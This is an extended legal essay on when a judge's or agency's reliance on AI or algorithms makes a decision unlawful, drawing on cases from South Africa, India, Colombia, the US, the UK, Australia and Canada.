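A judge who copies a party's submission can do harm even after thinking hard about the case. In *Crinion v IG Markets*, a 2013 English case quoted by a reader beneath Slaw's article, the appeal judge Stephen Sedley wrote that technology had made copying "seductively easy". He considered it unacceptable even when the copied words reflect the judge's true thinking, because a judgment should explain to the losing side why it lost. The court nevertheless let the judgment under appeal stand. An AI draft might satisfy Sedley better than a copied submission would, since a program can answer the losing side's arguments at length, but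 the explanation may not be the judge's own.

### Handing over judicial power

American courts have a separate body of law on judges who openly give their power to someone else. *The Judicial Nondelegation Doctrine* (Iuliano, 2023) collects 1,355 cases from 1789 to 2021 in which a court ruled on such a delegation. In an 1898 Mississippi case, a judge left a murder trial to visit a sick friend and appointed a local lawyer to run it. The appeal court rejected the arrangement, although an Indiana court had accepted a similar one in 1884. Courts now let probation officers schedule a convicted person's restitution payments, and one California court let a therapist decide when a parent's visits should resume.

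Iuliano complains that judges in these cases usually declare that nobody may delegate judicial power and then go straight to a ruling on the delegation before them. He would borrow the test for Congress, which may delegate power if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide whoever receives it. For a judge who uses AI, the principle would have to be in the instructions. "Decide this case" contains no such principle, while "Explain why the tenant's payment in March defeats the landlord's claim" leaves the program much less to decide.

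That distinction is useful, but the law behind it fits AI badly. The therapist's decision takes effect without the judge's signature, whereas an AI draft has no legal force until the judge signs it. A court could therefore say that a judge who signed a draft without reading it had delegated nothing. Iuliano defines delegation as giving power to another "entity", and he asks whether a judge who ties alimony to the Consumer Price Index has delegated anything. A price index has no bearing on who should win a case. A language model has not been appointed to any role, but one that assesses which witness to believe does work much more like the therapist's.

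### The arbitrator's assistant

The older case that most resembles the use of an AI draft began in South Africa in 1999. Peter Reynolds, an attorney with about forty years' experience, arbitrated a dispute over the sale of a business. Both sides agreed that he would have an assistant, Dario Milo, and later agreed to pay Milo 300 rand an hour. The sellers lost their claim and asked the courts to set the award aside, at first because of mistakes they found in it. After they received the fee schedules, they also complained that the award was really Milo's work.

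In *Total Support Management (Pty) Ltd v Diversified Health Systems* (2002), Smalberger held for the Supreme Court of Appeal that an arbitrator may use an assistant but may not let the assistant take over the decision. The question was whether the arbitrator had "exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues".

Reynolds said that he had discussed the dispute with Milo throughout and told him what the result would be and how to set out the award. Milo wrote the first draft while Reynolds was away in Cape Town. Reynolds disagreed with parts of it and spent 15 hours considering and rewriting it. The fee records supported this account and nobody produced evidence against it, so the award stood. Reynolds had also made a serious mistake about which points were in dispute, but Smalberger treated it as an honest error. In England, Popplewell (2017) likewise refused in *P v Q and ors* to remove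 two arbitrators whom one party accused of improperly delegating their work to a secretary.

Smalberger's test applies to a machine better than the other tests do, because it concerns what the decision-maker did rather than who or what helped. A judge could reach a view on each issue, give that view to the program, and rewrite the draft that comes back. But Smalberger also relied on the parties' agreement to an assistant who would do substantial work. Litigants do not choose their judge and rarely have a say in the tools the judge uses.

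Milo, now a partner at a law firm, applies the case to AI in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (2026). He expects courts to set aside an award if the arbitrator effectively delegated the decision to a program. He cites a report that Quebec's Superior Court did so where an award contained invented authorities. But he thinks properly informed parties can agree to give AI a larger role. The American Arbitration Association already offers this for low-value construction disputes without witnesses. Its program summarises each side's case, the parties check the summaries, and the program drafts an award for a human arbitrator to review and finalise.

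The association's arbitrator starts with a proposed award, whereas Reynolds settled on the result before Milo wrote anything. The arbitrator can still reject the proposal, but the experiments on advice suggest that bad advice does more damage when people see it before forming their own view.

### FJL v TGO

Milo told his story because of a ruling that three High Court judges in Johannesburg gave on 31 July 2026. *FJL v TGO* (Wright, 2026) sets out the background. A couple divorced in 2019, and the father agreed to pay for their two children's private schooling. In November 2025 he asked the court to let him move them to a cheaper school. An acting judge (a lawyer sitting temporarily as a judge) refused and ordered that the children stay where they were. In March 2026 the same acting judge refused the father permission to appeal and ordered that the children stay at the school while he asked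 a higher court for permission. The father then brought an urgent appeal against that last order.

Shortly before the hearing, the father's lawyers gave the court a list of errors in the March judgment. The ruling refers to 11 errors, but its table has 12 entries:

- Eight entries give a wrong reference for a real case. Anyone who looked up the reference for *Tyte Security Services* would have found *Masako v Masako* instead.
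- Three entries concern quotations. One passage that the acting judge credited to a 2017 judgment came from two other cases.
- One entry is a case that does not exist, "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA", which the acting judge cited in five paragraphs.

The acting judge had attributed some of these references to the mother's junior lawyer, but both sides agreed that the lawyer had not supplied them. The senior librarian of the Johannesburg advocates' society confirmed the list.

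The father's counsel argued that misuse of AI might explain some of the errors. Wright dismissed the appeal in 20 short paragraphs, and one other judge agreed with him. He thought the order was correct because the father was wealthy and moving the children during the school year would disrupt their lives. He saw no need to "enter the lists about AI". Both sides accepted that the errors had not made the order void.

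The third judge, Ingrid Opperman, agreed that the appeal should fail but wrote separately. She called AI the "most plausible explanation", at least for the *Lubbe* case. She made no finding that the acting judge had used it, because he had not yet had a chance to explain himself and she thought it improper to ask him in private. Section 34 of South Africa's constitution gives everyone the right to a fair public hearing before a court. If she had been able to conclude that the reasoning was AI-generated and that "the true decision maker was a machine", she would have found that the father's rights had been infringed.

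Other courts do not have to follow this view. Neither of the other judges joined it, and it concerns facts that Opperman did not find. She looked for a reported case in Britain, Canada, Australia or the United States in which a judge had handed the reasoning or the outcome to AI, and found none. In South Africa she found a case in which a court paused disciplinary proceedings until it could review the rulings of a chairperson who had cited non-existent authorities.

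A case could meet only one of the two conditions in her sentence. Suppose a judge decides that the children should stay and asks a program to write the reasons. The reasoning is AI-generated, but a human chose the outcome. Another judge might ask the program which parent should win and then write the reasons personally. Opperman lists "drafting support" among the generally accepted uses of AI if the judge verifies the output, so she would probably allow the first arrangement. The second comes closer to what she condemned as handing the decision to "a robot", even though the judge wrote the reasons.

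Opperman also left the order in place, after going through the case again using real authorities and reaching the same result. She sent her judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates South African lawyers, and asked it to investigate the acting judge. The outcome seems fair to the parents, who got a fresh decision from human judges. But it depended on an appeal, and a parent who couldn't afford one would have been left with the March judgment.

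### India's "iota" test

Four weeks earlier, the Supreme Court of India had dealt with similar errors much more severely in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026). A bank had begun insolvency proceedings against a company that had guaranteed a loan. A tribunal in Mumbai let the case proceed in 2024, and an appeal tribunal agreed in 2025. The Mumbai tribunal had relied on six precedents, all of them faulty. Three of the citations did not exist. Two others were correct, but the paragraphs the tribunal quoted were not in those judgments. The sixth gave the wrong name for a real judgment and included another non-existent paragraph. The bank swore that its lawyers had cited none of the six and said the tribunal had found them through its own research. The appeal tribunal repeated the list without noticing the errors.

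The Supreme Court of India set both decisions aside and told the Mumbai tribunal to decide the case again, preferably within two weeks. It expressed no opinion on who should win. It held that a court must set a decision aside if even "an iota of fake or hallucinated material" entered the process, even if the material did not affect the result. It called such a decision "no decision in the eyes of the law". The judges added that they were not restricting the "rightful use of AI". In March, the same two judges had observed that a trial court's reliance on invented judgments may amount to misconduct and not just an error of law, according to LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Flags Trial Court Citing “AI-Generated Fake Judgments”, Terms It Misconduct* (2026).

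Opperman quoted the Indian ruling at length but did not follow it. If she had, *Lubbe* alone would have been enough to overturn the order that kept the children at their school, even though real cases supported it.

The Indian test is much easier to apply than Opperman's, because anyone with access to the law reports can check whether a case exists, and nobody has to work out what the judge was thinking. It also gives judges a strong reason to check their citations. But it does not measure how much a judge relied on AI. If a judge worked on a case for a month and then asked a program to tidy the footnotes, one invented case could invalidate the whole judgment. Another judge might sign an AI draft without reading it, and the decision would stand if every citation was real.

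Meliniotis (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, expects invented authorities to be a temporary problem, and warns that an argument against AI judging that rests on such malfunctions won't last long. For now, an invented case is often the only visible sign that a judge has relied on a program. Such cases will probably become rarer as programs improve, even though judges may be relying on the programs more.

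The test may also require more investigation than it first appears. A tired human could easily have made most of the eight wrong references in *FJL v TGO*. If "fake or hallucinated material" excludes ordinary slips, a court has to find out how each mistake arose, which means asking how the judge worked after all.

### Deciding before asking

In January 2023 a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, was hearing a claim for an autistic child whose health insurer wanted the family to pay fees for therapy. He asked ChatGPT several questions, including whether autistic children were exempt from such fees, and quoted its answers in his judgment. In judgment T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court held that he had not violated anyone's right to due process, because he had reached and justified his decision before he turned to ChatGPT. It also said that AI must not replace judges in reasoning about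 the law, weighing evidence or deciding, and it told the judiciary's governing body to issue guidelines.

The order of events also helped in the older cases. Reynolds had told Milo the result before Milo wrote the draft, and the American trial judge had announced who won before he asked for proposed findings. In all three cases, the reviewing court could identify a point by which the human had decided.

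This makes the sequence a practical test but an incomplete one, because judges sometimes discover while writing that the result they had in mind doesn't hold up. A judge who decides quickly and has a program supply fluent reasons loses that check. The program can usually produce arguments for either side, so the judge may never learn that the reasons were weak.

A US appeal court has raised a different worry, about how judges' use of AI looks to the public. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, decided an appeal in an election case whose trial judge had told the Wall Street Journal that he used AI as an aid in some of his work. Judge Edith Jones wrote that it was "uncertain" whether he was referring to this case. She quoted a senator's statement that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment" and added that the public must not perceive judges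 as outsourcing their judgment. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* reproduces the passage.

The remark did not affect the result, and Jones did not define a substitute. Her concern for public perception is still stricter in one way than the Canadian test, because that test's reasonable person knows all the relevant circumstances, while most members of the public know only that a judge used AI. Reynolds could have satisfied Smalberger completely and still looked to a newspaper reader as if he had let his assistant decide.

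The table shows how three judges would fare if a court asked who made the decision, as Smalberger and Opperman did, or what the decision contains, as the Indian judges did.

| What the judge does | Who decided? | Does it contain invented material? |
|---|---|---|
| Decides, has AI draft the reasons, rewrites them, and misses one invented case | The judge, so the decision stands | Yes, so the decision is void |
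| Asks AI who should win, checks that every case it cites is real, and signs | The machine, if anyone can prove it | No, so the decision stands |
| Reads only an AI summary of the evidence, then decides and writes alone | Apparently the judge | No, if the summary is accurate |

Neither test would catch the judge who reads only the summary, although the program chose all the facts on which that judge relied.

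### Guidance by task and guidance by responsibility

Some court systems try to prevent these disputes by listing what judges may use AI for. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) reports that Brazil's rules ban certain uses, such as predicting from someone's personality whether they will reoffend, and require safeguards for others classified as high-risk. South Africa's judges resolved in 2026 that their policy should separate administrative from adjudicative work and set out permitted and prohibited uses "with specificity". They plan to start with transcription, translation, case management and summaries of documents.

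The guidance for judges in England and Wales, updated in October 2025, relies more on verification and personal responsibility. As Opperman summarises it, judges may use AI but remain personally responsible for everything issued in their name. The guidance warns that the output may be inaccurate and tells judges not to put confidential information into public systems.

Lord Justice Birss, an English appeal judge, used AI in a way that fits this approach when he asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law for a judgment he was writing. He said he already knew the answer and could recognise that the summary was acceptable. A judge new to the area would find the same summary much harder to check.

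Verification also catches misstatements in a draft more reliably than omissions. Suppose a draft cites ten cases. The judge can confirm that all ten exist and that the draft describes them correctly, yet still miss an eleventh that supports the other side. To find it, the judge would have to redo the research.

Holding judges personally responsible settles who answers for a mistake, but it doesn't limit how much they rely on AI. A judge who signs a draft unread is as responsible for it as one who wrote every word. Meliniotis argues that a binding decision needs a human author who can claim the result as their own judgment and answer for it. This better describes what people want from a judge, but it is still hard to tell an author from someone who merely signed.

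A list of tasks is clearer than a duty to take responsibility. A judge knows what "Do not ask AI who should win" means, and a record of the judge's questions to the program would show whether the judge obeyed. In practice, most guidance combines the two approaches. The first English guidance, in 2023, also advised judges against using AI for legal research and legal analysis, and Opperman accepted her list of permitted tasks only if the judge checks the output. Because a list is easier to follow and enforce, it matters whether the permitted tasks are as harmless as they sound.

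### Does the task line hold?

Law professors Coan and Surden argue in *AI and Constitutional Interpretation* (2024) that using AI never removes the judgment calls from a hard case, but moves them into the choice of program, the wording of the question and the instructions about method. They call this the "law of conservation of judgment".

Their simplest example concerns the Third Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars the government from housing soldiers in a private home in peacetime without the owner's consent. They asked two programs whether it would also stop a state governor from moving into someone's house. ChatGPT's answer was no, because a governor is not a soldier. Claude's was yes, because the amendment protects homes from government intrusion in general. Both readings are defensible. The first rests on the literal meaning of the words and the second on their purpose, but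 neither answer was presented as a choice between the two.

Coan and Surden then had both programs decide two real Supreme Court cases, on abortion and on race in university admissions. When the professors specified no method, the programs followed precedent and upheld both abortion rights and affirmative action. The programs reached the same results when told to decide as liberal judges who believe the Constitution's meaning evolves, but they overruled the precedents when told to follow the Constitution's original meaning. When the professors answered the programs' initial responses with standard counterarguments, the programs consistently changed their answers.

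Those programs date from 2024, and newer ones may be harder to persuade to change their answers. But the argument doesn't depend on programs being easy to persuade. Even if a program never changed its answer when challenged, that answer would still rest on reading "soldier" either literally or in light of the amendment's purpose, and a judge who adopted the answer would also adopt that choice.

This makes it hard to draw the line by task. Asking what the Third Amendment covers is legal research, which Opperman's list allows. But in a case about a governor and a house, the answer would decide who wins. A judge could therefore get the outcome from AI without breaking a rule against asking for it.

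Summaries have the same problem. Meliniotis imagines someone who must decide a construction dispute with hundreds of pages to read and very little time. A program that summarises the pages has to choose which delays matter, which notices are central and how to describe each side's position. Over time, he suggests, the decision-maker turns from an author into an editor, and perhaps into a "mere publisher".

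An accurate summary can also steer a judge. Suppose the employee in a dismissal case was late nine times in a month, seven of them after her employer changed her shift. A summary could include the shift change or leave it out. The judge could check either version against the file and find no mistake, but the two versions suggest different results.

Coan and Surden approve of judges using AI for research, drafting, summarising long briefs and testing their reasoning against counterarguments. They think it might eventually help with routine constitutional questions, though someone would have to decide which questions are routine. Some tasks, such as transcribing a hearing, involve very little judgment. In England, when a defendant in an online money claim admits the debt but asks for time to pay, an algorithm already sets the instalments, and either side can ask a judge to reconsider. This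 is a decision by a machine, but it covers only how an undisputed debt is repaid.

Their argument does show that the name of a task is a poor guide to how much judgment it involves. Summarising is harmless when the parties agree on the dates, but it can decide the case when they disagree about which events matter. A rule could therefore depend on what the parties dispute instead of on the type of task. On every contested point, the judge would read each side's filings and note a provisional view before asking a program about it. On uncontested points, the judge could use AI freely and check the output.

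Reynolds did roughly this with Milo. The rule would have exposed the choice about the word "soldier", since the governor's lawyers would have argued for one reading and the homeowner's for the other. It would also use up much of the time that AI is supposed to save, because contested points take up most of a hard case. It would give the least protection to people without lawyers, because their filings often don't show what they should be disputing.

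## When does an agency's use of a computer make its decision unlawful?

Someone who loses a benefit or is refused a grant or visa can often ask a court to review the agency's decision. The court usually decides only whether the agency acted within the law, rather than deciding the claim afresh. It applies doctrines that judges mostly developed for human officials. Courts can use those doctrines to hold many badly automated decisions unlawful. It is less clear that they can do so when an official relies too much on a program that happens to be right.

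### Did the agency give good reasons?

In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires courts to set aside federal decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court took this to mean that an agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts led to its choice. Suppose a program recommends refusing a disability claim because of an old medical report, and the official copies that reason even though a newer report contradicts it. A court could set the refusal aside, as it could if the official had studied the file at length and made the same mistake without the program.

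State courts apply similar tests. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) describes a New York case about software that rated teachers by their pupils' test scores. The court found one teacher's rating arbitrary and capricious because the model had statistical flaws and the teacher could not tell how to earn a satisfactory score.

Language models make this kind of review harder, because they can supply the reasons as well as the result. The Regulatory Review's *AI as 'Arbitrary' Intelligence* points out that when a user asks a model to explain its answer, the explanation may not describe how the model produced it. The article compares this to pretext, where an agency hides its real reason behind a more respectable one. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected a contrived explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census. The problem could soon extend beyond individual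 claims to regulations, since the Trump administration has reportedly signalled that it intends to use AI in writing them.

The comparison with pretext is imperfect because an official who gives a pretext knows the real reason, while one who copies a model's explanation may sincerely believe it. If the official checks the explanation against the file and finds it convincing, the agency has a genuine reason, regardless of how the model produced the explanation. Without that check, the agency has only plausible text, but a court would see no difference between the two decisions.

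Nevada's unemployment agency has planned a system that could produce many such decisions. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025) describes how Google software would read the hearing transcript and evidence in a disputed claim and draft a ruling for a human referee to sign or revise. The agency expected to cut the process from three hours to five minutes. A claimant who lost could go to court, but the court could not substitute its judgment for the referee's. Judges defer on questions such as which witness to believe because the referee is supposed to have weighed the evidence. If the referee just signed the draft, the court would be deferring to the software.

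Engstrom (2024) writes in *The Automated State* that much of American administrative law offers only "shallow review" of what agencies do. The law also leaves some decisions, such as whom to investigate, almost entirely unreviewed, so an agency could let software choose its targets with little risk of having to justify the choice in court.

### Could the person contest the result?

The US Constitution also forbids the government from taking a person's liberty or property without due process, which usually means notice, an explanation and a fair chance to object. Lawyers challenging automated decisions have had more success with this argument, and the best-known example is from Arkansas.

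Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas visited disabled people at home, filled in a 286-question survey and decided how many hours of care the state would pay for, up to 56 a week. The state then began using an algorithm to make the decision by sorting people into tiers. Calo and Citron report that the people who sued had lost an average of 43 percent of their hours. The algorithm recorded an amputee as having no foot problems because the person had no foot. At the federal trial, the algorithm's designer checked one plaintiff's case by hand and found an error that nobody at the agency had noticed.

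The federal judge barred Arkansas from automating these decisions until it could explain them. In a second lawsuit, a state judge stopped the agency from using the algorithm because its public consultation had been inadequate. Arkansas agencies must consult the public before making a rule, and this one had not explained that an algorithm would replace the nurses' judgment.

Arkansas relied entirely on its algorithm, since nobody could move a person to another tier even if the person's needs changed. But neither ruling set a limit on reliance. Under those rulings, the state could have kept an algorithm that no human could override, provided that it consulted properly and explained each result.

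In a lawsuit by teachers in Houston, a federal court also put procedure before accuracy. The school district had scored teachers with a private company's secret software and sacked some who scored badly. The court accepted that the district denied teachers due process if they could not check their own scores. It rejected a separate argument that the scores were too unreliable to use at all, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". By that standard, Calo and Citron explain, a scoring system would be rational enough even if it were right only a little over half the time.

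In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal court in Idaho examined the accuracy of a tool the state had built to set budgets for disabled people's care. More than 18 percent of the records behind it contained incomplete or unbelievable information, and the state knew that up to 15 percent of people would not get enough money. The court held that using such an unreliable tool arbitrarily deprived people of their property, and it called for regular testing and a robust appeals process. An agency that depends on a tool it knows to be defective relies on it too much by almost any definition. The court could reach its conclusion without asking how any official had used the tool.

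South Africa's High Court reached a similar result in January 2025, in a case about a monthly grant of 370 rand (about $23) for people with almost no income. The Conversation's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) explains that regulations made in 2022 moved applications entirely online and often treated the computer's decision as final. The system checked applicants' bank accounts and outdated government databases, and it could count any deposit as income, even a loan or money held for someone else. Applicants could appeal only online. The number of people receiving the grant fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, but that drop does not show how many eligible people were refused.

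The court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated checks. The government has appealed, and in August 2026 the case was awaiting a hearing in the Supreme Court of Appeal. Adding a human reviewer would not have fixed the main faults, because an official who checked each refusal against the same databases and counted the same deposits as income would have refused many of the same people.

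### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In May 2026 a federal judge in New York held that the government had acted unlawfully when it cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds scholarship, museums and archives (McMahon 2026, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*). Officials had based their decisions partly on a chatbot's answers.

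Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the White House's cost-cutting body, had run the cancellations. The endowment's own staff had already rated its grants for links to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel among those the staff had not linked to DEI. He gave ChatGPT short descriptions of the projects, asked whether each related "at all to DEI", and told it to explain its answer in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and neither man read the grant applications. ChatGPT answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, a whaling museum's new exhibition, and old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra.

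The government could not point to one grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reason for linking it to DEI. McMahon found no evidence that he or Cavanaugh had meaningfully reviewed those reasons. A court will rarely get stronger evidence of rubber-stamping, but McMahon did not hold the cancellations unlawful because of it. The judge gave three other grounds:

- The government had punished people for the viewpoints in their projects and for their perceived association with President Biden, which the First Amendment forbids.
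- It had picked out grants by race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics, which violated the right to equal protection.
- DOGE had no legal authority to end the endowment's grants.

All three would still have applied if Fox had spent a year reading every application and reached the same conclusions himself. McMahon did not rule on whether the cancellations were also arbitrary and capricious.

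Fox's reliance on ChatGPT did affect one part of the argument. The government suggested that any discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon replied that the chatbot was the government's "chosen instrument" and that officials had adopted its answers wholesale, so the government had to answer for everything ChatGPT wrote. If other courts follow this reasoning, an agency will gain nothing by blaming the computer, and an official who signs without reading will be responsible for all the program's mistakes.

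The ruling about authority more directly addresses who made the decision. Congress gave the power over these grants to the endowment's chairperson. The acting chairman, Michael McDonald, objected to cancelling some of them but told Fox that "it's your decision". DOGE staff wrote the cancellation letters and typed McDonald's signature on them. He did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT. McMahon concluded that Fox and Cavanaugh had made the decision and lacked the authority to do so. This ground would have been much weaker if McDonald had asked ChatGPT the same question and cancelled the same grants himself, even though ChatGPT's role would have been the same.

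According to the Free Speech Center, the endowment has begun to restore the grants.

### Did the official keep an open mind?

British courts have a doctrine that focuses more directly on the official. When a law gives officials discretion, they must exercise it in each case. They "fetter" that discretion if they treat a policy or someone else's view as settling the matter in advance. They also may not let someone else make the decision for them.

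A company called Lavender benefited from both principles in 1970. It wanted to dig gravel on farmland, but the housing minister's policy was to refuse such requests unless the agriculture minister agreed. The agriculture minister objected, so the housing minister refused permission. The High Court overturned the refusal because the housing minister had in effect let a colleague decide. An official who refuses every disability claim that a program recommends refusing lets the program decide in much the same way.

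Citing *Lavender*, Kazim and Tomlinson argue in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023) that following a computer's prompt unreflectively could amount to fettering. They also identify other grounds that might apply. An official who considers only the prompt may have ignored something relevant, and one who uses a score for a purpose it was not designed for may have considered something irrelevant. An official who does not take reasonable steps to find out the basic facts may have breached the duty of inquiry. When they wrote, courts had not applied any of these principles to automation bias.

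Kazim and Tomlinson expect that judges will often be able to avoid deciding whether an official relied too much on a computer. Suppose a program's summary omits a letter from the claimant's doctor, and the official refuses the claim without mentioning the letter. The claimant can point to the omission, and the court can set the refusal aside without asking what caused it. The case would be harder if a program sorted claims by risk and officials refused every claim it marked as high-risk. A court might then have to decide whether the officials had become too dependent on the program, which Kazim and Tomlinson call "very complex territory".

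The court could not presume that officials had deferred to the program. Kazim and Tomlinson describe three Dutch experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, with 2,854 participants in total, on decisions about renewing teachers' contracts. Participants were no more likely to follow a numerical prediction when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a human expert. In the third experiment, civil servants were less likely to follow the algorithm. The researchers connected this to a recent scandal in which the Dutch tax authorities had used an algorithm to flag families claiming childcare benefits. Officials who have used a reliable program for years may behave differently, but a claimant would need evidence about the particular office.

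The ban on fettering also sets a fairly low standard. It prohibits officials from deciding with a closed mind, but an official can agree with a program very often and still have an open one. The official who followed 97 of 100 recommendations could offer the three rejections as evidence of an open mind, even if those were the only three files the official had read. Pasquale notes that American courts do not have this doctrine.

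### Does a decision need a human mind?

Australia's Federal Court went further in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). A taxpayer who owed tax and interest received a letter from the tax office that appeared to say a lump sum would settle the whole debt. He paid the lump sum, but the tax office then demanded the interest. It explained that an official had entered information into a template system, which generated the letter, but nobody had decided to waive the interest.

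Two of the three judges accepted this. They held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, so the letter was not a decision. The third, Justice Duncan Kerr, dissented because he thought the legal idea of a decision had to adapt to automation.

Here the requirement of human thought protected the agency, although it might be expected to protect people against computers. The taxpayer had done what the letter asked, but the tax office was not held to the letter because its own official had not thought about it. If courts applied the majority's reasoning widely, a benefits agency might be able to disown an approval that an official had sent without reading. A claimant who was refused in the same way could perhaps argue that the agency had not yet decided the claim, but would then have to wait for a decision.

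An older Australian doctrine is more useful to people who object to over-reliance. In *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), a minister had to consider written representations about a sacred site before ruling on a proposed development, but he relied on a summary. Justice Burchett said the minister could have help finding out what the representations contained, but had to judge their worth himself. Justice Kiefel said a "mere summary" was not enough, because a minister who reads one is considering "someone else's view" of the representations. This reasoning would also apply to an official who reads only a program's summary of the file, however carefully the official considers that summary.

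The duty in *Tickner* came from a particular law that required the minister to consider the representations personally, and it is hard to apply to a large file. Pasquale mentions a later immigration case, *Carrascalao*, with more than 700 pages of submissions, and suggests that the minister should at least read the core arguments and the points that might decide the case. The court held in 2017 that 43 minutes was not long enough for the minister to consider properly whether to cancel two men's visas. This is about as close as a court has come to quantifying consideration, though the court measured the minister's time and not any adviser's influence.

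Canada's Federal Court has taken almost the opposite approach. Canadian immigration officers use Chinook, a program that displays applicants' details in a spreadsheet and offers standard wording for refusals. In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), a man who had been refused a work permit argued that the software had made the decision. The judge found that an officer had made it, using information the software had assembled. In the judge's view, the court had to assess whether the decision was reasonable on the record, regardless of whether the officer had used AI.

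That approach spares courts from investigating how officers use the software, and applicants can still win if the reasons ignore important evidence. But standard wording can be vague enough to fit many files. If an officer refuses an application because the applicant's "personal assets" are insufficient, a judge may find the refusal reasonable without being able to tell whether the officer looked at the bank statements or just accepted the suggested text.

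### Software that decides which questions to ask

These doctrines are easiest to apply when a computer produces something that an official can accept or reject. The Social Security Administration's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT) influences decisions less visibly. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, explains that examiners must use it when they first decide a disability claim. Regulations set out five steps, including asking whether the person has a severe impairment and whether they can still do their previous work. The program takes examiners through those steps with screens and required fields, then assembles their answers into a standard document that becomes the agency's official explanation.

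An examiner could read every page of the file and answer every question honestly, yet consider the evidence only in the order and form that the screens allow. The examiner has no recommendation to override, so an override rate would not reveal this influence. If the law allows a line of reasoning but the program has no place for it, that reasoning will probably not appear in the official explanation. A judge who reads the explanation will see nothing missing and, Talbert argues, would have no reason to suspect that the software, rather than the examiner's judgment, had left it out.

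Talbert describes only one specific change to eCAT, and it is fairly modest. In one version, the agency altered the program so that examiners could not inadvertently base a decision on rule 204.00, but it did not amend the regulations. Because the change was meant to prevent mistakes, it may simply have made examiners follow the law more accurately, and it is not evidence that anyone wrongly lost a benefit.

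Talbert's second example is stronger. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses a program to recommend whether to detain people, and at one point the agency removed "release" from the program's possible recommendations. One study estimated that this halved the number of releases. An officer who followed the program as often as before would have released fewer people, so a measure of reliance would not have detected the change.

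Talbert wants courts to treat some software as a rule. US agencies must usually publish a binding rule in draft and invite comments before adopting it, though matters of internal procedure are exempt. Under Talbert's proposal, this duty could apply to a program that meets three conditions: officials must use it for decisions about benefits, liberty or other protected interests; its design restricts, across many cases, reasoning that the law permits; and that design shapes the record that courts review.

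The state ruling in Arkansas provides some support, since the judge objected that the agency had not told the public about the algorithm during its consultation. A court could apply Talbert's test by examining the program's screens, without finding out what any examiner was thinking. But no one can challenge a restriction until someone notices it, so Talbert also wants agencies to disclose the features that determine which options officials see.

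### Is the existing law enough?

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that existing law can accommodate machine learning, in which programs find patterns in data. In Calo and Citron's summary, Coglianese and Lehr reason that a machine-learning system always meets the "intelligible principle" test for power that Congress delegates, because its designers must specify a goal. They also see less danger in delegating to an algorithm than to a private company, because an algorithm has no interests of its own.

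On this view, an agency can also give adequate reasons for a result without being able to trace every calculation. An inspector who fines a company for storing meat too warm must show that the thermometer was accurate, but need not explain how it works. Similarly, an agency could explain what its program was designed to do and what data it uses, and show through tests that it is at least as accurate as the staff. The Supreme Court has told judges to be especially deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science". Automation might even serve administrative law's longstanding aim of keeping officials from acting on whims or private interests.

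Calo and Citron think this confuses a legal test with the reason for having it. Courts allow Congress to give agencies so much power because agencies are supposed to have expertise and to adapt their decisions to individual circumstances. An agency that leaves its decisions to a program it does not understand has given up the qualities that justified its power. They point to Arkansas, where officials admitted they did not know how their system worked. They also doubt that a mathematical goal is anything like an intelligible principle for officials to follow.

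Comparing a program to a thermometer makes sense only where someone can check the program's answers in another way. An inspector can check a thermometer against a second one, and an agency can have reviewers decide a sample of benefits claims again. But the agency has no equivalent check on a value judgment, such as whether a project deserves public money.

But most of Calo and Citron's examples are programs that would also fail an accuracy test. In Michigan, a system that accused unemployed people of fraud was wrong at least 90 percent of the time. Engstrom complains that critics keep citing Michigan, and predicts that there will be a success for every such failure. Requiring thorough testing before use would have stopped Michigan's system and probably Idaho's, whether or not anyone at the agency understood the software.

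The two sides disagree more sharply about a program that has passed every test and makes fewer mistakes than the staff, but that nobody at the agency can explain. Under Coglianese and Lehr's argument, the agency could let the program decide. Calo and Citron would not ban such technology, but they want agencies to choose tools that add to the agencies' own expertise. Their concern matters in practice because an agency that has lost its experts may not notice when the program starts to go wrong.

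No court has turned that concern into a test a claimant could use. The concern might have more effect on how much courts defer to agencies. In 2024 the Supreme Court stopped judges from deferring to agencies about what unclear laws mean, but judges still defer on many technical and factual questions, largely because of agencies' expertise. A judge could reasonably defer less to an agency that cannot explain its own program. The agency could still rely on the program but would have to prove more in court.

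### Reasons, results and reliance

Two refusals of disability claims show what triggers each doctrine. In the first, the official signs without opening the file, but the program's refusal is correct and its reasons are sound. In the second, the official reads the whole file and thinks hard about it, but adopts a serious mistake from the program. The table gives the likely outcome of each case under the relevant country's law.

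| Doctrine | Signs unread, and the refusal is correct | Reads everything, and adopts a serious mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary-and-capricious review (US) | Probably lawful | Probably unlawful |
| Due process (US) | Lawful if the claimant gets notice, an explanation and a chance to object | Unlawful if the claimant has no fair way to contest the mistake |
| Fettering discretion (UK) | Unlawful, if the claimant can prove it | Lawful on this ground |
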